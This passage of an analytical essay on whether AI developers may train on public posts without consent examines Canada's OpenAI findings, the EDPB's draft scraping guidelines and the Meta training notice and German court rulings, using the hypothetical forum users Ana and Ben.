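The federal Office accepted that the filter will probably miss some information about private individuals in future datasets, including details posted years ago or by other people without their knowledge. It thought the amount might be small and allowed OpenAI to rely on implied consent. But the fact that the filter protects most other people is no evidence that these individuals consented to the use of their information.

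The Office can reply that risk has always been part of the test for implied consent, which is why sensitive information usually requires express consent. Dougherty's account of consent partly supports this, because it requires more evidence of agreement when a misunderstanding would do more harm. By reducing the risk, OpenAI reduces the evidence it needs, but it still needs some, and Ben has done nothing that could serve as evidence. In his case, the Office has replaced consent with its own judgement that the remaining harm is acceptable. That may be sensible policy, but calling it consent wrongly suggests that Ben made the decision.

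### Whether public awareness creates implied consent

The federal Office's other reason was that people's expectations have changed. Many people have now used a chatbot or seen an AI summary above their search results, so they are more likely to know roughly how developers train models. The Office inferred that they are also more likely to expect OpenAI to train future models on public pages.

People's expectations change, and the regulators had already accepted that they had changed with search engines. It would be odd for the law to treat a post written today by someone who knows about AI training the same as one from 2012.

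The Office offered little evidence that most people have reached this point. It cited no survey of what people know about training data, and someone can use a chatbot every day without wondering where its text came from. In the same report, the regulators rejected the idea that people who posted without privacy settings would have expected AI training even after ChatGPT's release. If people now expect it, they must have started to between late 2022 and May 2026. The Office did not say when, and a developer would need to know that to decide which posts it may use.

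A more serious problem is that the Office changed the date at which it measured people's expectations. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the regulators considered what people could have expected when they posted and when OpenAI trained the models. For future models, the federal Office considered what people expect now. Under this approach, OpenAI could not infer Ana's consent to using her 2012 post for GPT-4, but might be able to infer it for a later model, even though she has done nothing in between.

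If Ana has since heard about AI training, leaving the post online could suggest consent, provided she remembers the post and can still delete it. But many people have forgotten what they wrote in 2012 or lost access to the account, and OpenAI may already hold copies. She can ask the company to filter her information out of future training, but it will do so only if it can verify that the information is uniquely hers. British Columbia's law is stricter because it requires the person to have provided the information for the purpose in question. Ana could not have done this in 2012 because she had never heard of AI training.

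Relying on awareness could also reward companies for ignoring the law. People know about AI training largely because ChatGPT became famous, and the regulators found that OpenAI had built its early models unlawfully. If the resulting publicity makes later training lawful, a company can gain by scraping first and waiting for the public to notice. The remedy adds to that publicity, since OpenAI agreed to publish a blog post for Canadians and promote it in the media. Publicity alone would not have been enough, though, because the federal Office also required safeguards.

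Ben's position stays the same however much the public learns about how OpenAI trains its models. He might know all of it and still not know that his sister once described his illness on a forum.

### Responses since May 2026

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and said it had complied with the law in most respects. During the investigation, it had argued that Canada's privacy laws may not suit technologies where a company has no direct relationship with the people concerned. According to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*, a spokesperson described the process as collaborative and said OpenAI had published the promised blog post. The spokesperson added, "We care very deeply about protecting our users' privacy", though Ana and Ben may not be users.

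The company also promised that by 6 August it would expand its help article about training data and warn people who use ChatGPT without an account, before they type anything, that it may train on their chats. By 6 November it was to report on its controls over archived datasets and test a safeguard that stops its models from giving the names or birth dates of public figures' children and other young relatives. It must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has kept all its commitments.

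In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, Dufresne (2026) said that OpenAI's measures would address his concerns under the federal law. Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, was harsher. In the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026), she called it "unfortunate and disappointing" that technology companies had moved so fast without first making sure they followed privacy law. Canada had regulated private-sector privacy for nearly two decades when ChatGPT appeared. McLeod and Dufresne both want legislators to modernise the law.

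The three provincial regulators can issue binding orders, but in May they only made recommendations and said they would monitor OpenAI's progress. A company can therefore keep operating in Alberta or British Columbia after the regulator finds it lacks consent, at least until someone issues an order or goes to court. The courts may also change what consent requires under PIPEDA. The Supreme Court of Canada heard Facebook's appeal in a case partly about consent on 19 March 2026, and had not ruled when the regulators reported on OpenAI.

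The federal government introduced Bill C-36 less than six weeks after the report. If Parliament passes it with the legitimate-interests exception that one law firm describes, OpenAI could argue directly that training is useful, that it needs the data and that its safeguards are good enough. The federal regulator could judge those arguments without inferring that anyone had consented. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec would still have their own consent rules.

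## The European draft guidelines on scraping without consent

The Canadian federal regulator interpreted implied consent broadly enough to cover OpenAI's future models. European regulators don't need to do this, because the GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it meets the conditions of another legal ground. In its draft guidelines of July 2026, the EDPB deals with consent in two paragraphs and gives far more space to what a developer must do if it doesn't have consent.

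### Two paragraphs on consent

The EDPB writes in paragraph 44 of its draft guidelines that consent is "most probably" unavailable, because a scraper can hardly identify everyone and get their answers before its crawler runs. It adds in paragraph 45 that posting on an open page is not consent to scraping for a specific purpose, and some people don't even know that their data is online.

In Canada, OpenAI had cited the same difficulty as one reason for inferring consent, but the board more sensibly treats it as a reason to think consent is missing.

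The word "probably" allows for exceptions. A developer that wanted posts from a single forum could pay the operator to ask its members, and those who said yes could give consent in the European sense. Ana might be one of them, but nobody would ask Ben, because he isn't a member.

### The three conditions of legitimate interest

A developer that relies on legitimate interest instead of consent has to meet three conditions. Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot on text from Ana's forum and thousands of other sites.

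The company must first identify its interest, which has to be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. This is not difficult, since the board has already accepted that developing a conversational assistant or a fraud detection system can be a legitimate interest. For a general-purpose model whose uses are still undecided, the board recommends that the company describe the aim of the development, including whether it is commercial or scientific. "To build a general-purpose model and sell access to it" would apparently be enough, although Ana would learn very little from it.

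The second condition is necessity. Using the data must serve the company's purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it that is equally effective. The board suggests narrower collection criteria, synthetic data, or replacing names with placeholders. A developer can nearly always argue that an alternative is not equally effective because real text trains a better model, but evidence can sometimes settle the point. Blurring faces hardly affected the test results of models trained on CommonPool, so it would be hard to argue that the unblurred faces were necessary.

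Most disputes will be about the third condition, the balancing test, which weighs the company's interest against the interests of the people in the data, including their interest in controlling what happens to it. The board also worries that people who feel watched will censor themselves, and that a model connected to a search tool could identify someone who meant to write anonymously. The people's interests weigh more when the data is sensitive or collected indiscriminately. It also matters that personal data is hard to delete from a trained model with present techniques. The company may take into account how likely each harm is, given its safeguards.

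If people's interests and rights outweigh the company's interests, the company can add mitigating measures and weigh them again. It might leave out pages behind a login, publish an updated list of the sites it scrapes, or let people object in advance. The board warns against counting measures that the law requires anyway. But its own list of measures that can change the result includes promptly deleting unnecessary data, which the GDPR already requires.

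The company does the weighing itself. *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, advises developers to document a balancing test tailored to the project. A regulator sees the result only if it asks, and Ana may never see it.

### Expecting to be scraped

In the balancing test, the board also considers what people can reasonably expect, which is the closest it comes to asking what Ana knew. In Example 4, a person uploads data to an open content-sharing platform that doesn't prohibit scraping and tells users that it may happen. The board concludes that the person can reasonably expect third parties to scrape the data to develop AI. In Example 5, the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated visitors) and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data, so its users cannot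 reasonably expect scraping for that purpose.

The user in Example 4 still hasn't consented. She can foresee the scraping and resent it, like the traveller who knows about the pickpockets. Consent would have settled whether the company had a legal ground. Her expectation is only one of several considerations. It gives her interests less weight against the company's, but hers may still prevail if what she posted was sensitive enough. A regulator also attributes that expectation to people in her position without finding out what she actually thought.

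A company cannot create the expectation of scraping just by publishing a notice. The board writes in paragraph 63 that meeting the GDPR's information duties is not enough by itself, though a regulator may take the information into account. Otherwise any developer could make its scraping "expected" by describing it on a page that the people affected never see. The warning in Example 4 is more useful because it comes from the platform, which deals with the person directly, and because nothing else on the site contradicts it.

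Hinfey, the Zyte lawyer who objected to the board's use of robots.txt, argues that the two examples make a technical setting "close to decisive". That overstates it, because in both examples the platform also tells its users its position on scraping. The board also treats technical barriers as lowering people's expectations only if people know about the barriers. It remains unclear how the board would treat a platform that blocks crawlers but tells its users nothing about scraping, as many websites do.

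The draft does not specify which date to use when judging what people could expect. A recital of the GDPR refers to what people can expect "at the time and in the context of the collection" of their data. For Ana, that could mean 2012, when the forum collected her post, or the year a crawler copied it. She could not have expected AI training in 2012, but perhaps could have by the time of the crawl. Canada's federal regulator faced the same problem.

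Neither example fits Ben, because both concern people who upload their own data. The board's rule of thumb is that people are more likely to expect reuse of data they made visible to everyone themselves. Ben did not do this, and the platform warned Ana rather than him.

### A voice generator and a text model

The board uses two more, very different examples to distinguish lawful from unlawful scraping. In Example 6, an organisation collects many public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator. It does nothing to protect the recordings or limit malicious uses, and the board rules out legitimate interest as a legal basis. Unlike Pistilli and Trevelin's voice actor, who had at least agreed to make audiobooks, these speakers had not agreed to anything.

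In Example 7, an organisation developing a text generator uses only open sources in which the people concerned "have manifestly made the content public", and leaves out copyrighted works whose owners have opted out of data mining. It limits the model's tendency to memorise and repeat its training data, restricts problematic output, helps people exercise their rights when it can identify them, and lists its sources in a public privacy policy. The board thinks the balancing test "may generally be considered as met".

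Hardly any large crawl would satisfy the first of these conditions, because a crawler can't distinguish Ana's words, which she made public herself, from Ben's diagnosis, which he did not. A developer would have to use only sources where people write only about themselves, which people rarely do. The most common real case is probably a company with good safeguards and a dataset that includes many people in Ben's position, and the draft gives no example of it.

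Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, finds two other faults in this part of the draft. One concerns legal authority, since privacy regulators cannot in principle decide whether a scraper has infringed a website's copyright or database rights, and EU law makes a different body, the AI Office, responsible for supervising copyright opt-outs for general-purpose models.

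The more serious fault is that companies get credit for the effort of filtering a chatbot's answers, even though the personal data stays in the model and the intrusion isn't reduced. How far this criticism is right depends on the harm. A working filter removes much of the danger if Ben fears that a stranger will learn his diagnosis from a chatbot, but it does nothing for him if he objects to a company holding the diagnosis at all. The board recognises both interests but doesn't explain how a filter, which serves only the first, should be weighed against the second.

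### Health data that a crawler picks up by accident

A developer with a legitimate interest still needs one of the GDPR's exemptions for health data to scrape Ben's diagnosis. One exemption covers data that a person has manifestly made public, which might include what Ana wrote about her own health but not what she wrote about Ben's.

The board first advises developers not to collect such data, by filtering it out and excluding categories of websites that by their nature contain it. A patient forum looks like a clear example of such a website, so a developer that followed the draft closely would probably never copy Ana's thread. This would protect Ben better than any notice, and nobody would have to find him. A thread about illness on a gardening forum would still get through.

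For whatever gets through, the board borrows from *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on search engines. The court held that the ban on using sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The search engine need not check every page before indexing it, but must respond when someone asks. The board thinks that a developer may be able to rely on this reasoning if four conditions hold:

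- its activity has relevant similarities with a search engine's;
- it collects sensitive data only incidentally;
- it can't feasibly tell how much it has collected;
- it takes measures to stop that data from spreading, such as deleting it once found, testing whether attackers can extract it from the model, and filtering answers.

Privacy World replies that the court could be flexible because a search engine can undo the harm by removing a result for the person who complains, and anyone can check that the result has gone. A developer cannot remove one person's data from a trained model in that way. The board partly concedes this by recommending filters for now and "unlearning" techniques if they ever become reliable. It leaves regulators to decide whether the first condition is met, and they could well hold that the inability to remove data from a model makes training too different from search.

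### The duty to tell people

Article 14 of the GDPR requires a company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned to notify that person, normally within a month. The company must say who it is, what it wants the data for, which legal ground it relies on, where the data came from and what rights the person has. Taken literally, this would require every developer that copied the post to message both Ana and Ben.

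A company is exempt from telling people if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To judge whether the effort is disproportionate, the company compares it with the effect on people of not being told. The board says the company should make this comparison for the dataset as a whole, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. An exempt company must still publish the information, usually on its website. It has to list its sources as fully as it can and explain which types of source are missing and why.

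The board warns companies not to rely on the exemption routinely unless they are working on public archives, research or statistics. Privacy World takes this to mean the exemption is essentially unavailable for commercial training. That reading is hard to reconcile with the board's Example 2, where it excuses an AI developer without mentioning research.

| | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands or millions | 5,000 |
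| Source | Social media pages and discussion forums | A closed user group |
| Age of the data | Up to 20 years | Two years |
| Identifying details | No direct identifiers | Full names, email addresses and participant numbers |
| Use | Training an AI model | Fine-tuning a language model |
| What the developer must do | Publish the information and take safeguards, such as leaving out pages that directly identify people | Tell each person individually |

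The answers are sensible, but the two cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. Five million people would be easy to contact if their email addresses were in the data, while five thousand known only by nicknames might be impossible to reach. If the purpose is to spare companies a hopeless search, the deciding factor should be whether they have a way to reach people. The board also considers the size of the collection, so a developer who copies more has a better excuse for telling no one. The board could answer that the effect on people also grows with the collection, and that the excuse comes with a duty to put safeguards in place.

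Example 2 also assumes an unusually tidy dataset. Elsewhere in the draft, the board gives names, pictures and contact details as examples of data that directly identifies someone, and scraped pages contain many of these. The developer in Example 2 leaves such pages out, which is better for the people on them than an email would be. But it has to recognise the pages first, and it could easily miss the one with Ben's first name.

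In Example 3, the developer needs a legal ground for the scraping even if it tells the 5,000 members. Elsewhere, the board recommends leaving out data that people can see only after logging in. The Harvard team that copied students' Facebook profiles was in much the same position as this developer.

### When a Polish company told 90,000 people

A case from Poland shows that some people object when a company tells them it has copied their data. Bisnode, which sells business information, had copied the details of more than six million people from public registers, most of whom ran or had once run their own small business. It emailed the roughly 90,000 people whose email addresses it had, and more than 12,000 of them objected to the use of their data. For everyone else, it put a notice on its website. It had postal addresses and telephone numbers for many of them, but argued that registered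 letters would cost over 30 million zloty.

In March 2019, Poland's data protection authority fined the company about 943,000 zloty, then around €220,000. The authority did not accept that the cost made informing people disproportionate, and pointed out that the law did not require registered post. In December 2019, an administrative court in Warsaw upheld the duty to inform people who were still in business or had suspended it. It set aside the part of the decision about people who had closed their businesses, along with the amount of the fine. The distinction makes some sense, since a letter to a defunct business may never reach its former owner.

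About 13 per cent of the people who got an email objected. At that rate, around 800,000 of the other six million would have objected had they known. The estimate is rough, because people who list an email address in a business register may be quicker to respond than others, and they were objecting to a commercial database, not to AI training. Even so, a company that publishes a notice on its website and hears nothing has probably learned very little about what people want.

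Legally, Bisnode resembles Example 3 more than Example 2, because the company had addresses. The court's reasoning would not help Ben against a developer that has only his first name and town.

### Too lenient or unworkable

The American advocacy group EPIC told the board in October 2026 that the draft should "go further". EPIC thinks companies can almost never lawfully scrape for AI training, and it wants the board to state more firmly when they cannot. It also objects that the draft leaves out data brokers, who scrape data before they find buyers for it. The board's advice on what to do before collection would therefore not cover some of the companies that collect the data.

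The board's only answer on brokers is that the law still applies to them. This doesn't help much, because a developer who buys a finished dataset can't go back and set narrower criteria for the crawl. On the larger point, the board insists on judging case by case. It has little choice under the GDPR, because a test that always comes out the same way isn't a balancing test. EPIC's complaint is still fair if almost no real dataset meets the conditions of Example 7, because the board could then have written plainly that most scraping for general-purpose models fails.

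Critics on the other side think that nobody could comply. Privacy World argues that the GDPR depends on companies knowing what data they hold, and that the board imposes the usual duties right after conceding that the owner of an untargeted crawler does not know this. The board itself writes that it is "not obvious how to meet the principle of accountability" with datasets from such crawlers, but that companies must still meet it. Privacy World concludes that regulators will in practice check whether a company kept good records of its efforts.

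The board can partly reply that developers choose to crawl without criteria. The draft expressly allows training on large volumes of data, so long as the personal data in them is necessary, and a company that picks its sources will know more about what it has. This won't satisfy a developer that wants to use the whole web. De Champris, of the technology trade association CCIA Europe, quotes a speaker named Drouard, who said of the board's earlier work on AI that protecting people means "not asking for their consent" but filtering data and giving them rights. The board's draft takes roughly this approach, so the dispute is mostly about how much filtering is enough.

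### A right to object that depends on knowing

A company that relies on legitimate interest must let people object. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. European law offers this right in place of consent. But people can't object to something they don't know about, and the exemption from individual notice applies to those least likely to find out. The company neither asks for their consent nor notifies them, in both cases because it can't reach them.

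The board acknowledges that even people who know about scraping find it hard to put their data out of reach, and it offers two remedies besides the compulsory website notice. A developer can publicise its collection as widely as possible, for instance through online articles, and keep its list of scraped websites up to date. It can also create an opt-out list on which people identify themselves on particular websites, including before any collection begins.

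The opt-out list is the better remedy, because an objection made after training comes too late to remove anything from the model. Ana could enter her username and the forum's address, but she would have to do so separately for each developer, before its crawler reached the forum. The list is useless to Ben, who doesn't know the thread exists. The board also presents both remedies as optional measures for companies that need help with the balancing test.

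A defender of the draft could say that objecting was never meant to be the main protection, and that excluding sensitive sites and removing names help people who will never hear of the developer. These measures are a reasonable way to protect Ben, though they again leave the decision to others.

### What is still to be decided

The guidelines are not yet final. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, and in mid-November its website still offered only version 1.0. The final version may take a long time. Comments on another set of guidelines, about how the GDPR fits with the EU's law on online platforms, closed at the end of October 2025, and the EDPB (2026) did not publish its report on them until the following September.

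Legislators may change the law before then. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The clause on AI and legitimate interest was Article 88c.

The member states changed their minds about the article. In February 2026 the board and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported it on condition that it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026), but by April the member states were explicitly against it. Their compromise text in June still left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). When they agreed on a common position on 21 October, the article was back, renumbered as 88bis.

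Commentators disagree about how much it would change. KIberblick says the new article refers to the existing provision on legitimate interest, Article 6(1)(f). If so, a developer would presumably still have to show necessity and pass the balancing test, and the article would mainly settle whether AI training can qualify at all. By contrast, the privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), expects regulators to assume that an AI company's interest outweighs people's rights, even for people who were never its customers and for data that is decades old. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation".

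The member states added references to the right to object and to companies' general duty to provide safeguards. noyb points out that both would apply without being mentioned. If its reading is correct, the right to object would become almost Ana's only protection against a developer, and the weakness of website notices would matter even more than it does now. The package might also settle the status of health data that crawlers collect by accident. *Caught in the web*, an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the proposals would create an explicit legal basis for processing this data, with robust safeguards, so developers would no longer need the comparison with search engines.

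Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the common position in October, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), while noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. They may both be right, because the German objections that Rudl describes were about cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Its camps were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

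## Meta's notice to its European users

A company that scrapes the web usually can't contact the people in its data, but Meta could contact most of the people in its data through its Facebook and Instagram apps or by email. In April 2025 it told users in the European Union that it would train AI models on their public posts, and gave them about a month to object before it began. Meta relied on legitimate interest, so it did not ask for consent.

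Suppose Ana lives in Germany and also told Ben's story in a public Facebook post in 2012. Ben has never had an account with Meta.

### A failed start in 2024

Meta had tried to do this a year earlier, in June 2024, when it emailed European users about a privacy policy change that would take effect on 26 June. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) calls the email cryptic. Readers learned of the AI training only if they followed the email's links through several documents, and the objection form was so hard to find that news outlets published step-by-step instructions. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024) accuses Meta of making the process "deliberately cumbersome".

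Meta postponed the training after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns. The Commission leads the supervision of Meta across the EU because the company's European base is in Dublin. In September 2024, the Commission asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models, which the board gave that December. Meta took the opinion as confirmation that its original plan had been lawful.

### The notice and the objection form

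Meta announced the new plan on 14 April 2025 in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans*. The company would train its AI on adults' public posts and comments and on what people typed to its AI assistant. It would leave out public data from the accounts of under-18s, and private messages unless someone in the chat shared them with the AI. Meta explained this to users in app notifications and emails, which linked to an objection form.

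The email was fairly plain about how far back Meta would go. Meta wrote that it would use everything users had shared publicly "since you created your account", according to the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025), which later heard a case about the training. Ana could therefore have worked out that her 2012 post was included. Meta sent these emails on 17 and 19 April and had notified all users by the end of the month. Training began on 27 May, so users had four to six weeks' notice.

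Users could leave the form's box for reasons empty, as heise online's *Meta is allowed to use your public data* points out, though the law allows a company to require reasons. Users could also keep posts out of the training by making them private. On Facebook, a single setting did this for every past post, but on Instagram, users had to make the whole account private.

The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) complained that Meta was treating 27 May as a deadline, although the GDPR lets people object at any time. Meta's announcement did say "at any time", but a late objection achieves less. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that an objection only affects future training, so anyone who first opened the email in June was too late to keep their data out of training that had already happened.

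Even a timely objection did not cover everything about a person. By September 2025, Meta stated on its privacy pages that it might still train on information about objectors in other people's public posts and captions. If Ana's cousin had posted publicly about her, Ana's form would not have stopped Meta from training on that post.

### What the Irish regulator obtained

On 21 May 2025 the Data Protection Commission announced that Meta had made significant improvements, though the commission did not approve the training. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) credits the commission's recommendations for clearer notices, a longer notice period and a simpler form that worked inside the apps and in every European country. Meta also told people how to make all their posts private, and kept the form open for more than a year in total. Other changes required no action from users. Meta updated its measures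 for removing identifying details from the data, filtering the datasets and filtering the model's answers, and it rewrote its risk assessments.

These were real gains over the 2024 email, and a regulator had to intervene to get them. But most of them improved a procedure that only account holders could use, and only the filters made a difference for Ben.

The Data Protection Commission obtained the changes without opening a formal case. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), its report on its supervision of AI, describes this kind of work as voluntary engagement with companies before they launch a product, separate from its formal inquiries. The Commission therefore made no finding that the training was lawful. It asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked and said it would keep monitoring the company.

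### The Cologne case

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW tried to stop the training before it began. On 12 May 2025 it asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an interim injunction covering users' public posts, but not their chats with Meta's AI. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day. In interim proceedings, German judges make only a summary assessment and accept facts that are more likely true than not.

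The association argued that Meta had not shown that it needed the posts, since Meta could train on anonymised or synthetic data, or only on people's conversations with its AI. It also argued that the safeguards would not work well enough in practice, and that the posts would inevitably include sensitive data, such as health information, which the GDPR generally bans companies from processing. Because Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset, the association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which prohibits the largest platforms from combining personal data from two of their services without the user's consent.

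The last argument could have forced Meta to ask for consent, but the judges read "combine" as linking one person's data across services to build a profile. Under that reading, putting partly de-identified fragments from both services into one collection did not count as combining. According to Pesch, two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side, said the judges had taken the opposite view there and changed their minds overnight.

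On necessity, the court accepted that Meta wanted an assistant familiar with regional customs and saw no sufficiently reliable way to build one without regional posts. It rejected web scraping as an alternative, partly because scraping would intrude on people much more. Meta's notices and objection form would not have protected anyone whose data came from elsewhere.

### What users could expect

The court found that users could reasonably expect AI training only on what they had posted since 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. Meta then postponed the plan, but its intention was clear. The Hamburg privacy commissioner, whom the judges consulted, would have chosen 27 May 2025 instead.

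The judges found no such expectation for older posts. For a long time, most people knew nothing about training AI on large amounts of data. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they might have expected companies to scrape open web pages, but social networks often have protections against scraping, and Meta's terms address it. Users had little reason to think Meta would do with their posts what it tried to stop others from doing. The commissioner also distinguished between improving Facebook, which users might expect, and building a separate AI model that anyone can use.

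Meta submitted press releases from other AI companies to show that scraping was common. The judges answered that an industry's possibly abusive habits don't determine what people may expect. This is a good answer to the worry that developers who scrape for long enough create the convention they then rely on. The court also judged older posts by what people could have known when they posted, whereas Canada's federal regulator was willing to consider what people know now.

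By this reasoning, Ana could not have expected Meta to train on her 2012 post. The court allowed it anyway because she could easily object or make the post private, so her interest did not outweigh Meta's. It thought that the notice was clear and that six weeks was long enough. The court admitted that ordinary users could hardly assess the technical questions involved, but anyone in doubt could still object.

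Users' protection depended almost entirely on the notice. A user who missed it had neither expected the training nor had a practical chance to prevent it, and the court had no figures on how many would miss it. The court relied on a Meta manager's statement that the form worked. Pesch criticises this because the statement did not meet the formal requirements for sworn evidence.

### People in other people's posts

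The judges recognised Ben's problem. When an account holder mentioned someone else in a post, only the account holder could object or hide the post, even if the other person also used Facebook. Nobody could object on behalf of accounts belonging to institutions such as schools and kindergartens, so a child in a school's public photograph depended on the school to take it down.

The court still let Meta use these posts because it thought the intrusion fairly small. Anyone could already read them and find them through a search engine. Meta was removing some identifying details, and something that appears only once in an enormous dataset will probably not resurface in a model's answers. For these reasons, training on Ben's diagnosis may do him little harm, but the court did not claim that he had agreed to it.

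Ben's diagnosis is also health data. The court accepted that the exemption for information people have made public themselves did not cover him, because Ana cannot waive his protection. It then relied on the EU court's ruling on search engines and sensitive data, as the EDPB's draft guidelines did a year later. It reasoned that if a company isn't looking for such data, the ban applies to a particular item only after the person concerned asks for its removal, so Ben would have to ask Meta to remove a post he has never seen.

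The judges supported this reading by pointing to the EU's AI Act, which aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. They reasoned that its drafters knew developers train on scraped data and wrote no special permission for the sensitive data it contains, so the drafters must have assumed that such training was possible. This inference is weak because the AI Act leaves the GDPR essentially untouched, as the court itself noted, so the drafters may have left the ban as it was. Pesch objects more directly that the GDPR does not allow companies to use sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interest.

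Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) recommended the decision's reasoning to any company that wants to train AI on customer data. noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) stresses that the ruling was only interim and that a court would make the final decision in the main proceedings.

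### Rulings and regulatory action since then

At the Cologne hearing, the Hamburg commissioner announced his own urgent proceedings against Meta. He dropped them after the judgment, in favour of a common European approach.

A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then asked the court in Schleswig to stop the training, which had already started. On 12 August 2025 the court refused because SOMI had waited too long. It had known of the plan since April and did not apply until 27 June. Pesch finds this strange because the training SOMI complained about was still going on. The judges measured the delay from Meta's public announcement and its messages to users, which were meant to help people object. Two of the users who received the messages were on SOMI's board or staff.

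The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court was blunter than the Cologne court about what the data contained, though it did not decide whether the training was lawful. It thought Meta's announcement made it obvious that adults' public posts would include information about children and other third parties. Meta had conceded that its model might, with very low probability, output personal data about private individuals, and the judges concluded from this that such data must be in both the model and the training data. Meta also told the court that asking users for consent would be disproportionate.

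Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) treated LinkedIn much as it treated Meta. LinkedIn planned to train its own models on European members' data from early November 2025. According to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*, the regulator raised concerns and LinkedIn improved its notices, including its explanation of how to opt out.

On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission took a firmer line on private messages. Several companies had planned to train on messages that AI agents read after a user connects the agents to an email or messaging account. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) reports that the companies have now promised not to. It describes such training as a serious intrusion on "users and non-users", and notes that people who write to someone with an agent will probably not know the agent exists.

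This protects someone like Ben much better than an objection form. If he sends Ana a message about his illness and she lets an agent read it, the company is not allowed to train on it, even if nobody has told him about the agent. For public posts, however, the same statement refers people to their right to opt out, which Ben can't use for Ana's post.

A ruling on advertising may also matter for training. In 2023 Meta tried to base behavioural advertising on legitimate interest, and the EDPB had it banned. The General Court of the European Union upheld the ban, according to its press release of 9 December, *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026). The court found that Meta had not shown that less intrusive methods would fail, and that users could not reasonably have expected this use without their consent. The ruling doesn't settle the Cologne question, because profiling people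 to sell them things differs from training on public posts, but it does show that people who have an account with a company don't necessarily expect everything it does with their data.

### What people knew and wanted

In August 2025, the privacy group noyb, which opposes Meta's AI training, published a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany that it had paid the Gallup Institute to conduct (noyb, 2025). About 73 per cent had heard of Meta's plans, but only 40 per cent of Instagram users recalled Meta's notification in the app, and 39 per cent of Facebook users recalled its email. Twenty-one per cent of respondents aged 16 to 30 remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48 per cent of those over 60. Overall, just 7 per cent wanted Meta to use their data for AI training (10 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women).

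Some people will have read Meta's notice in April and forgotten it by the time Gallup asked. Meta rejected noyb's criticism. It told Meyer, a reporter for The Register, that it had sent more than 2 billion notifications and emails to people in Europe in 2024 and had notified every EU user again in 2025. Both sides can be right, since a company can notify everyone and still leave most people with no memory of it, but an objection form only helps those who noticed the message.

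noyb also estimated that 68.5 million EU users never heard of the plan, out of at least 274 million. That figure is a quarter of the total, whereas the 27 per cent in its survey would give about 74 million. Either number assumes that the rest of the EU resembles Germany, where lawsuits had put the training in the news, so awareness elsewhere may well have been lower.

The other 93 per cent were not necessarily opposed, since someone who does not actively want a company to use her data may be indifferent. But such a low figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that most people would have agreed if asked.

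Earlier research also found that people were unaware of some uses of their public posts. In 2018 Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users about academic research on tweets. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask first, although their answers depended on who was doing the research and what it was about. The survey is useful background, but using tweets in a university study is very different from using posts to train a commercial language model.

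In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public respondents, 90 per cent were against it and 4 per cent in favour. Among the practitioners, 64 per cent were against and 31 per cent in favour. The survey took place in 2025, and most respondents were in Europe. Many came through university mailing lists, Reddit and a site where people trade survey answers, so the percentages may not hold for any national population.

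The survey question was also about copyright holders, and Ben isn't one. Someone might insist that AI companies pay novelists but not care whether they train on forum posts, or think the reverse. The survey is good evidence that most of these respondents disliked companies taking creative work without permission, but it provides little evidence about the people described in that work.

### What silence meant

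If Ana saw the email, understood it and did nothing, her silence is better evidence of permission than anything a web crawler could find, because Meta had told her what it would do and how to refuse. Her silence might count as implied consent under British Columbia's privacy law, but it doesn't under the GDPR, and Meta didn't claim that it did.

*Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans' personal data* (2025), a notice on the Icelandic government's website Ísland.is, blurred the difference between consenting and not objecting. It stated that the processing would count as approved if Icelanders did not object.

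Meta could not tell Ana's silence from that of someone who had deleted the email unread. Based on noyb's figures, users who stayed silent without reading the email may have outnumbered those who, like Ana, had read it. Unless more than nine in ten users objected, Meta trained on posts by many people who would not have said they wanted it to.

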